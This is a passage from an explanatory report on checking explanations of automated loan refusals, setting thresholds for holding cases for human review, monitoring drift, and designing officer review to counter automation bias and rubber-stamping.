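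Separate checks also prevent a good result on one from hiding a bad result on another. An explanation that scores 0.3 for faithfulness and 0.95 for both stability and plausibility averages 0.73, which would pass a threshold of 0.7. *XAI-Refine* (2026), a system for research on predicting brain age, avoids this by capping its overall confidence at the level its weakest critical component justifies. It also takes no action when an explanation fails its faithfulness check, however strong the other evidence is.

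### Recomputing before holding

Some explanations fail only because the lender used a quick approximation. *Selective Explanations* (Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) describes a way to find and improve these. A fast program, trained to imitate SHAP, explains every case in one step. A separate measure estimates how far each fast explanation is likely to be from a careful calculation. One version of this measure is the amount of disagreement among 20 copies of the fast program, each trained with a different random seed.

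For the least certain cases, the method runs a slower calculation based on sampling and combines the two results:

final attribution = λ × fast attribution + (1 − λ) × sampled attribution

The weight λ depends on how uncertain the fast explanation is, and the researchers set it using earlier cases. Combining the fast and sampled attributions can be better than replacing the fast ones with the sampled ones. On two of the four datasets, the sampled attributions were less accurate, so using them alone made the explanations worse, while the combination improved them.

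The uncertainty measures were good at identifying the more accurate explanations. On income data, the average squared error of the fast explanations was 0.014 overall, but below 0.003 for the half with the lowest uncertainty. For a model that detects toxic text, the figures were 0.032 and 0.007. Recomputing only the least certain 20% of explanations also improved the worst ones on every dataset.

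Recomputing can fix only errors in the calculation. In the loan example, the lender already has exact Shapley values from 16 model runs, so more computation would not change them or show whether the lender chose the right reference case. If the values were instead estimated from samples, the lender could allow itself one recalculation, with ten times as many samples and the same reference case, and accept the result whatever it is.

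### What the threshold costs

In this invented example, a lender refuses 10,000 applications a year, and 1,000 of those refusals have bad explanations. A lenient rule catches 60% of the bad explanations and wrongly holds 10% of the good ones, while a strict rule catches 90% and wrongly holds 40%. An officer spends 20 minutes on each held case.

| Rule | Cases held | Officer time | Bad explanations released | Extra reviews per extra bad explanation caught |
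|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold nothing | 0 | 0 hours | 1,000 | |
| Lenient | 1,500 | 500 hours | 400 | 2.5 |
| Strict | 4,500 | 1,500 hours | 100 | 10 |
| Hold everything | 10,000 | 3,333 hours | 0 | 55 |

The last column compares each rule with the one above it. Moving from the lenient rule to the strict one adds 3,000 reviews and stops 300 more bad explanations, or ten reviews for each. The strict rule is therefore worthwhile only if stopping one bad explanation justifies ten reviews, which take about three hours and 20 minutes of an officer's time. The lender should count the harm to an applicant who never learns about a mistake in their file, as well as its own expected fines.

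Brom and Weigang give a formula that turns such a comparison into a threshold. They apply it to wrong decisions, but it works the same way here. If p is the probability that an explanation is good, releasing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C<sub>e</sub>, where C<sub>e</sub> is the cost of releasing a bad one. Holding it costs one review, C<sub>r</sub>. The lender should release it when:

p > 1 − C<sub>r</sub> / C<sub>e</sub>

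If a bad explanation counts as much as ten reviews, the threshold is 0.9. The lenient and strict rules then each produce a total loss equivalent to 5,500 reviews, but a threshold between them produces a smaller one. If the scores of good and bad explanations follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold holds about 2,770 cases and releases about 220 bad explanations, for a total loss equivalent to about 4,980 reviews.

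The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. For one model in Brom and Weigang's study, using the formula with uncorrected probabilities led to a loss equivalent to 0.99 reviews per decision, compared with 0.79 after a simple correction.

The invented rules, which correspond to an AUC of about 0.86, are also more accurate than REX was with real people. With an AUC of 0.64, catching 60% of the bad explanations would mean wrongly holding about 40% of the good ones, so the lender would hold 4,200 cases instead of 1,500. Catching 90% would mean holding about 7,900, which is close to reviewing everything.

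Stradiotti and colleagues suggest two simpler ways to set the threshold. One is to match the number of holds to what staff can handle, and the other is to hold a share of cases equal to the share of bad explanations in the training data. Neither accounts for costs. In this example, holding 10% of cases because 10% of explanations are bad would catch only about half of the bad ones, even with an AUC of 0.86.

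### Checking what the rule released

The lender won't know how many bad explanations it missed unless it looks for them. It should regularly take a random sample of the refusals it released and have someone check their explanations more thoroughly than the halting rule required. Repeating the same automated tests would miss the same problems.

If an auditor finds no bad explanations in 300 cases, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the released explanations are bad, because a true rate of 1% would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05). The strict rule in the example would probably not produce a clean sample. It releases 5,500 refusals, of which 100, or 1.8%, have bad explanations, so an auditor checking 300 would find five or six on average. If the auditor found five, the lender could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about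 3.5%.

Promising higher accuracy requires a larger sample. Brom and Weigang calculate that their method needs at least 58 released cases in the sample to promise 95% accuracy and 298 to promise 99%, even if all of those cases are correct.

Choosing the lowest threshold that meets the target on a sample is also risky. Brom and Weigang simulated choosing a threshold many times in each of 190 settings and counted a method as failing if it missed its accuracy target clearly more than 5% of the time. Taking the sample's accuracy at face value failed in 147 settings, while a method called Learn then Test failed in none. Learn then Test starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it only while a statistical test still supports the target. However, it sends more decisions to people, and in a separate check on new data its guarantee failed in two of six cases.

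Their audit also lists seven controls for running such a system: validating inputs, comparing the model with an independent one, logging every call, re-running a fixed set of test cases to detect drift, watching for anomalies, escalating uncertain cases and auditing a random sample of the decisions the model made alone. The random audit is essential because the cases escalated to people are the difficult ones and don't represent the rest. The researchers developed these controls to address wrong decisions, so a lender that uses them for explanations also needs to log each explanation, its reference case and its test results.

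### Triggers that no score can override

Some problems should halt a refusal no matter how well its explanation scores. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) identifies three for AI agents: required information is missing, the agent cannot confirm something its action depends on, or nobody has authorised a significant action. For example, an agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" should ask which Sarah, how much and why. The first three rows below adapt these triggers to lending.

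| Trigger | Loan example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The file has no card limit, so the program guessed one | Ask for the limit |
| Unconfirmed fact | The credit file may belong to someone with the same name | Check the identity, and hold if doubt remains |
| No authority | The lender's policy does not allow automated refusals for this type of loan | Get a decision from an authorised person |
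| Failed faithfulness check | Replacing the named factors barely changes the score | Recompute as planned, then hold |
| Forbidden influence | Changing only the applicant's religion reverses the refusal | Hold, and investigate the model |

A program can check the first and third triggers with certainty, because it only has to determine whether a field is empty and whether a policy permits the refusal. The other triggers require tests that can be wrong, so the lender should define beforehand what counts as failing.

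### What happens to the person during a hold

A held case needs a next step. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) lists four options for cases a model leaves undecided: manual review, a request for evidence, escalation under a policy, or rejection by default. Rejection by default would defeat the purpose of holding a refusal, because the applicant would still receive the refusal the rule had stopped. The paper also recommends keeping the routing rules separate from the model, so that any change to them is a documented change of policy.

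The lender must also set the interim outcome, which is what happens to the person until someone makes a decision. Where possible, the person should keep what they already have. A benefit claimant keeps receiving the current payment, and a platform user keeps their account. If a bank has blocked a payment it suspects is fraudulent, the block could expire after a fixed time unless a named employee renews it.

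A loan applicant receives no money while a decision is on hold, so a long hold can have the same effect as a refusal. Someone who needs a car by Monday to start a job gains little from an approval two weeks later. The lender should tell applicants that a person is reviewing the application, when to expect an answer, and how to send evidence or report an urgent deadline. In the United States, the lender must also complete the review in time to meet the 30-day notice deadline.

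If an authority makes interim payments to a new claimant and later finds no entitlement, the claimant may owe the money back. The authority should say at the start whether it would reclaim the payments.

### Unequal holding rates

The same threshold can affect groups differently. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers systems that withhold uncertain predictions from loan officers. Groups with little or incomplete credit data are likely to get more uncertain predictions, so they would wait longer and depend more on individual officers' judgement. The researchers argue that this difference in treatment can count as a disadvantage under the UK's Equality Act 2010. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that abstaining on uncertain cases can also widen accuracy gaps between groups.

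These studies concern uncertain predictions, but explanations could cause a similar problem, for example if the lender has few suitable reference cases for a group. Suppose the lenient rule holds 12% of 8,000 refusals in a majority group and 27% of 2,000 in a minority group, for 1,500 holds in total. Refused applicants in the minority group would then be more than twice as likely to wait.

Minority applicants are not clearly worse off, because the alternative to a hold is an immediate refusal. If officers approve 10% of the held applications in each group, 2.7% of the minority applicants who would otherwise be refused get a loan, compared with 1.2% of such majority applicants. The result would reverse if officers were much harsher on the minority group. The lender should compare the groups' waiting times and approval rates after review, as well as the number of holds. It should also compare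 how many bad explanations the audit finds in each group, since a low holding rate may only mean that the rule is missing them.

Sargeant and colleagues prefer showing officers every prediction, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. They consider this legally safer but are not sure it improves decisions. This approach suits unexplained refusals less well, because an officer who sees the score may look for reasons to support it.

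Another approach is to adjust an existing classifier to meet set limits on both abstention and disparities between groups, using the algorithm in *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021). A lender would need legal advice before using it, because treating applicants differently according to a protected characteristic may itself be unlawful. Collecting better reference cases for the affected group avoids that difficulty.

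### Drift and suspending the whole system

A threshold that suits the applicants and model a lender used to set it may not suit others. Brom and Weigang simulated new topics appearing in a stream of requests. After this change, a model with a fixed threshold missed its 95% accuracy target in 94% of the periods they checked. Resetting the threshold in every period cut this to 37%, but people had to label about 300 of every 1,000 cases. The researchers conclude that after such a large change, people need to decide what to do about the model itself.

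The same could happen to explanations when the lender retrains its model, adds an input or starts serving a different kind of customer. The number of holds may rise, but it may stay the same or fall if the quality score does not detect the new kind of bad explanation. The lender therefore needs several signals for when to suspend all automated refusals. The limits below are examples for a lender that makes 200 refusals a week and normally holds 15% of them.

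| Signal | Example limit | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | More than 45 in a week, when 30 are normal | The model, the data or the explanation program has changed |
| Audit results | More than 10 bad explanations in 300, if the lender tolerates 2% | The rule is missing too many |
| Backlog | Any held case older than 20 days | Officers cannot review cases properly in time |
| Forbidden influence | One case that a repeat test confirms | The model may treat many other people the same way |

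Chance alone would produce more than 45 holds in fewer than one week in 200. The backlog limit matters because officers with too many cases may begin approving the model's refusals without reviewing them.

Suspension greatly increases officers' work. Reviewing 30 held cases takes ten hours a week, while deciding all 200 refusals would take about 67. If the fault is in the model, the lender cannot rely on its approvals either, so officers would have to decide every application. A lender can reduce this work by keeping a simple scorecard ready as a replacement, because a scorecard's decisions can be explained exactly.

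Before restarting, the lender can run the repaired system on new applications without letting its decisions take effect, then set the threshold again and audit the results. It should also recheck the explanations for refusals sent since the last clean audit and reopen any case whose explanation fails. If it audits once a quarter and releases 170 refusals a week, up to about 2,200 people may have received refusals in that time.

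## Having a person write the rationale

Once the halting rule stops the loan refusal, an officer has to decide whether the lender should make the loan, and then write down why. The officer may approve the loan, or refuse it on grounds the model never used. If the officer starts from the model's refusal and looks for reasons to support it, the result is another unchecked explanation.

### What the officer sees, and when

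The officer needs the application, the inputs on file with their sources, the lender's policy, anything the applicant has sent, and a way to contact the applicant. *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a March 2025 consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), says reviewers should be able to consider facts the algorithm did not have. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist appointment that day.

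The officer should record a provisional decision and its grounds before the software shows the model's output. People tend to stick to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* cites a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges that found the same tendency.

Even if the score is hidden, an officer who knows that the halting rule holds only refusals knows that the model refused every application under review. The AP suggests mixing randomly chosen people into the group the algorithm selected. If the lender normally holds 30 refusals a week and adds ten applications that the model approved, an officer who guesses "refused" every time will still be right three times out of four. Adding 30 approvals would make that guess right only half the time, but reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take another ten hours a week. Those reviews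 would also give the lender an independent check of its approvals.

After the officer makes a first judgement, the lender can show them the score and the failed explanation, which may point to a record worth rechecking. The officer should change the decision only because of something in the file or the policy. The software should keep the first and final versions so that an auditor can see how often officers revise their judgement towards the model's score.

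### Authority and working conditions

An officer who is not allowed to depart from the model's result cannot make a fresh decision. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a bank where a loan officer has the final say, can consider a recent job change or temporary hardship, and can pause the system if it shows systematic bias.

Reviewers with formal authority to overrule an algorithm may rarely use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, and advisers could change the result. According to the AP, their handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and advisers rarely made one for fear of punishment. The AP therefore wants organisations to let reviewers overrule the algorithm without punishing them for mistakes, while still checking the quality of their work. It also warns against daily targets. Digital Policy Alert's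 *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists manageable workloads and real authority to override among the requirements in the AP's final guidance, published in July 2025.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, reaches similar conclusions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It asks that reviewers have stable contracts, fair wages, enough time for each review, and training that includes examples of the system's failures. It also wants them to have "fitting intentions", meaning that they try to protect the people affected.

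Employers can easily undermine those intentions. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system. Those who did were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and the professionals tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A lender that rewards officers for the number of files they close, or for low default rates alone, should expect those rewards to influence their decisions.

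### Two sets of reasons for the same applicant

A rationale has to state the facts, the rule, how the rule applies to the facts, and how the officer assessed the opposing evidence. Pasquale cites a similar standard for US government agencies, which must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

Suppose the lender's policy allows a loan if all debt payments would take no more than 40% of take-home pay and the applicant has no unexplained late payment in the past year. The policy also caps loans at £5,000 for anyone with less than two years of credit history. The applicant wants £4,000. The table compares reasons written to fit the refusal with a rationale from an officer who decided the application from scratch.

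| | Composed for the model's refusal | Written after a fresh decision |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Short history, high card utilisation, a late payment, many inquiries | The card statement shows £1,800 owed on a £6,000 limit, not the £2,000 limit on file. A bank letter confirms that a systems failure delayed the payment. Debt payments would take £600 of £2,400 monthly pay |
| Rule | The lender refuses unacceptable risks | The 40% limit and the late-payment rule |
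| Application | Together, the factors show an unacceptable risk | Payments would take 25% of pay, and the late payment has an explanation |
| Contrary evidence | None mentioned | The history is only 14 months long, but the loan is under the £5,000 cap. Four of the six inquiries came from one search for a car loan |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |

The composed version repeats the card company's mistake because its writer had no reason to open the statement. It sounds reasonable, but nobody could use it to find out what went wrong.

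Deciding afresh can also lead to a refusal. If debt payments would take £1,100 a month, or 46% of pay, the officer would refuse under the 40% limit. The applicant could dispute that ground by producing payslips. The ground would not explain why the model gave a score of 3.5, and the officer should not present it as if it did.

A skilled writer could fill in all four parts of a rationale for a decision that had already been made. The lender therefore can't rely on the text alone to show how the officer decided, and also needs the record of the first judgement.

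### Reviewers who follow the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system's output too much. Two experiments from 2026 recorded people's own answers before showing them advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. One group switched to incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0%, and the other at a rate of 3.9%.

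In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer on whether the percentage was above 25% to match the AI's. They corrected a mistake 29 times and abandoned a correct answer 38 times. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but the AI was right in many of the others, so 7% understates the risk when the AI is wrong. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, though it seemed to make them larger.

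A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much bigger effect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that 27 radiologists rated mammograms with an AI suggestion beside them, and that the researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The tasks differ too much to attribute the contrast with the 2026 experiments to the order of events alone, but the contrast is still a good reason for a lender to ask for the officer's view first.

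Reviewers do not always defer to the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies in which overrides were frequent. It also cites evidence that bias against Black defendants may explain some departures from the algorithm, so a high override rate does not prove good judgement.

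A high rate of agreement is equally ambiguous. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That could mean the system was usually right or that officers had stopped checking.

### Signing in bulk

The clearest allegation of rubber-stamping concerns the US health insurer Cigna. Its PxDx program looked for claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it, and company doctors then signed the denials. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, and that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each (summarised in NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, 2025).

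At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that a lawsuit by Cigna customers alleges a single medical director rejected 60,000 claims in one month. At the same speed, that would have taken 20 hours. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figures are right, the signatures added nothing to the program's result. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory".

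The courts have not yet decided who is right. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let the customers' case proceed. By August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers were questioning its witnesses. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the customers to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of a wider group. The trial was then scheduled for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the denials. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

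Some quick approvals of a machine's work are defensible. Pasquale mentions the law professor Adam Samaha, who argues that rubber-stamping can sometimes keep decisions good enough without using too many resources. For example, a doctor's opinion may add little when a claim lacks a required code. But the insurer should then say that the denial was automated and explain it as an automated decision, because a patient who thinks a doctor has judged their case may see no point in objecting.

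### Boilerplate and sincere mistakes

Officers who do read the file may still write the same paragraph every time. Standard wording saves time and makes decisions easier to compare. A column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw cites a doctoral thesis by the lawyer Jon Khan that argues for more standardisation in judges' written reasons. A lender can standardise the headings and the statement of each rule, but require officers to write the facts themselves and explain how the rules apply to them. A simple way to test a rationale is to replace the applicant's name with someone else's. If it would still read as true, it does not explain the decision.

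Honest, specific reasons can also be false accounts of how someone decided. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. The pair on the far right got 40% of the choices and the pair on the far left 12%. No shopper gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it.

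People will even defend choices they did not make, an effect researchers call choice blindness. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained why they had "chosen" the face in front of them, sometimes citing a feature that only this face had.

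These were quick choices with little at stake, and an officer who works through a file with a written policy has more to draw on. Still, a lender should not treat a rationale as a reliable report of why the officer made the decision. A rationale is useful because other people can check whether its facts are true and whether the policy supports the result. That check will not reveal an officer who applies the 40% limit strictly to some groups and leniently to others. To detect this, the lender must compare many decisions, or give different officers copies of a file that differ only in one detail, for example the applicant's name.

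### Reasons drafted by a language model

Officials increasingly have language models to help with this writing. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. According to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026), over 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work and 22.4% used one weekly or daily, most often for legal research. Ferrari (2026) reports that some courts in China use software that generates draft judgments.

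In the largest test so far, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly assigned access to JudgeGPT, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and Pakistani case law, among 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. Some of those given access were also trained to use it. At the median level of exposure to trained judges, a district resolved 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals per resolved case did not rise. This is encouraging about speed, but it rests on one year of court data after the training, and few appeals can also mean that losing parties found the reasons persuasive.

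In about a fifth of the prompts in the chat logs, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge asked the model to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning, or write an opinion or order, without giving it much input. Most of the other prompts were requests for information.

The first of these uses is easier to defend. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and co-author of the US survey, sometimes decides a case in a field he knows well and then has AI draft the ruling. A loan officer could do the same by giving a model the findings in the right-hand column of the table and asking for clear prose. The officer would then check that the draft added no facts or grounds.

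Drafts can contain serious mistakes. The R Street Institute describes federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey who withdrew rulings containing invented quotations and misstated case outcomes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Polish legal experts found that a draft by GPT-4.1 looked professional but raised a problem that was not in the case.

The argument from errors is less convincing for newer models. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated an experiment in which judges had reached the legally correct outcome only 52% of the time. GPT-5 reached it every time, and the researchers found no logical errors in its legal rationales. One experiment on one legal problem doesn't establish how well models handle disputed facts, but it shows that having a person write the reasons doesn't guarantee that they follow the law.

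Pasquale's main objection, which would apply even if every draft were correct, is that a legal opinion should reflect real engagement with the case, and an official who signs a model's reasons has not supplied it. There is then nobody who was persuaded by those reasons and would be ready to change the decision if they turned out to be wrong. Defenders of the practice reply that officials have long signed drafts written by clerks. Pasquale answers that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has experienced, and that some laws require officials themselves to consider the parties' arguments.

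His second answer is stronger because it does not depend on what models can do. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that an official who reads a fluent draft may come to believe sincerely that its reasons were their own, so asking whether they agree with it is a weak safeguard. It is better to have them record a decision and its main grounds before any draft exists. Legislators have begun to respond too, and in January 2026 the California Senate passed SB 574, a bill that would bar judges from delegating decisions to AI.

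### Checking the reviewers

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research which found that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to decide before seeing it. Having people decide first is therefore the remedy with the most direct experimental support, though the 2026 experiments described above suggest that it only reduces the problem.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If an officer can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a page to reverse it, the officer will confirm too many refusals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reviewers to document their reasons whether they agree or disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements.

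Time records can expose the worst cases. If reading the file takes at least five minutes, an officer who decided in 40 seconds needs to explain how. A long time is only weak evidence that the officer read the file, since an officer can leave it open during lunch.

Overturn rates are hard to interpret without a comparison. The AP treats them as a starting point for investigation and suggests planting misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice. Airports similarly insert images of fictional threats into X-ray screening and immediately tell screeners whether they caught them. A lender could plant invented applications with a wrong card limit. An officer who agrees with the model on 95% of real cases is probably reading the files if they catch 19 of 20 planted errors, but probably not if they catch only four. The AP warns that monitoring can also make reviewers less willing to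 challenge the algorithm, so the lender should explain the tests and use the results for training first.

A second reader helps most when working independently of the first. The EDPS distinguishes between two people who decide in parallel and a second person who reviews the first one's decision. Suppose each officer misses 30% of the mistakes in a file. Two independent officers would both miss 9%. If the second sees the first one's decision and accepts it half of the time without checking, the pair would miss 19.5%. Both figures assume that no mistakes are especially hard for everyone to catch, which is optimistic, and that the lender resolves disagreements correctly. Two readers take twice as much time, so the lender might reserve the second reader for large loans and for cases where the officer and the model disagree.

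Sampling finished decisions is cheaper, but the EDPS points out that it finds mistakes only after they have taken effect, and that people outside the sample don't benefit unless the organisation acts on what it learns. The EDPS recommends sampling risky cases more heavily and making sure the sample covers different groups.

Software can check every written decision before it goes out. The US Social Security Administration, whose judges rule on disability claims, uses a program called INSIGHT to flag about 30 kinds of possible error in draft decisions. For example, it flags a draft in which the judge finds that the claimant has certain physical limits but could do a job whose demands conflict with them. A person then decides whether each flag is right.

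A lender could build a simpler version that compares the figures in a rationale with the file, repeats the arithmetic and confirms that the policy contains the rule cited. It would catch an officer who wrote that £1,100 is 36% of £2,400, but it would pass a rationale that copied the wrong card limit from the credit file, because the two would match.

### Using rationales to improve the model

The AP wants organisations to adapt both the algorithm and the process in response to reviewers' feedback. Rationales are useful for finding faulty or missing inputs. If officers keep finding wrong credit limits from one card company, the lender can correct the data source. If they often excuse late payments caused by bank failures, the lender can add an input that records the cause. If they repeatedly reject the same ground, such as several inquiries from one search for a car loan, the model may be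 counting something it should not.

Retraining the model on officers' decisions is riskier. If officers followed the model in 95% of cases, most of the new training data would repeat the model's outputs, and the retrained model's agreement with people would be overstated. The lender should use only the blind first judgements for retraining. Even those may contain officers' biases, and held cases are not typical of all applications.

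Repayment records are better evidence than officers' opinions. When officers review applications and approve people the model would have refused, the lender eventually learns whether those people repaid, which it would never have learned if they had been refused.

A person's rationale also cannot make the model's original decision explainable after the fact. A language model trained on thousands of officers' rationales would learn to write like an officer, but its text would need the same tests as any other self-explanation.
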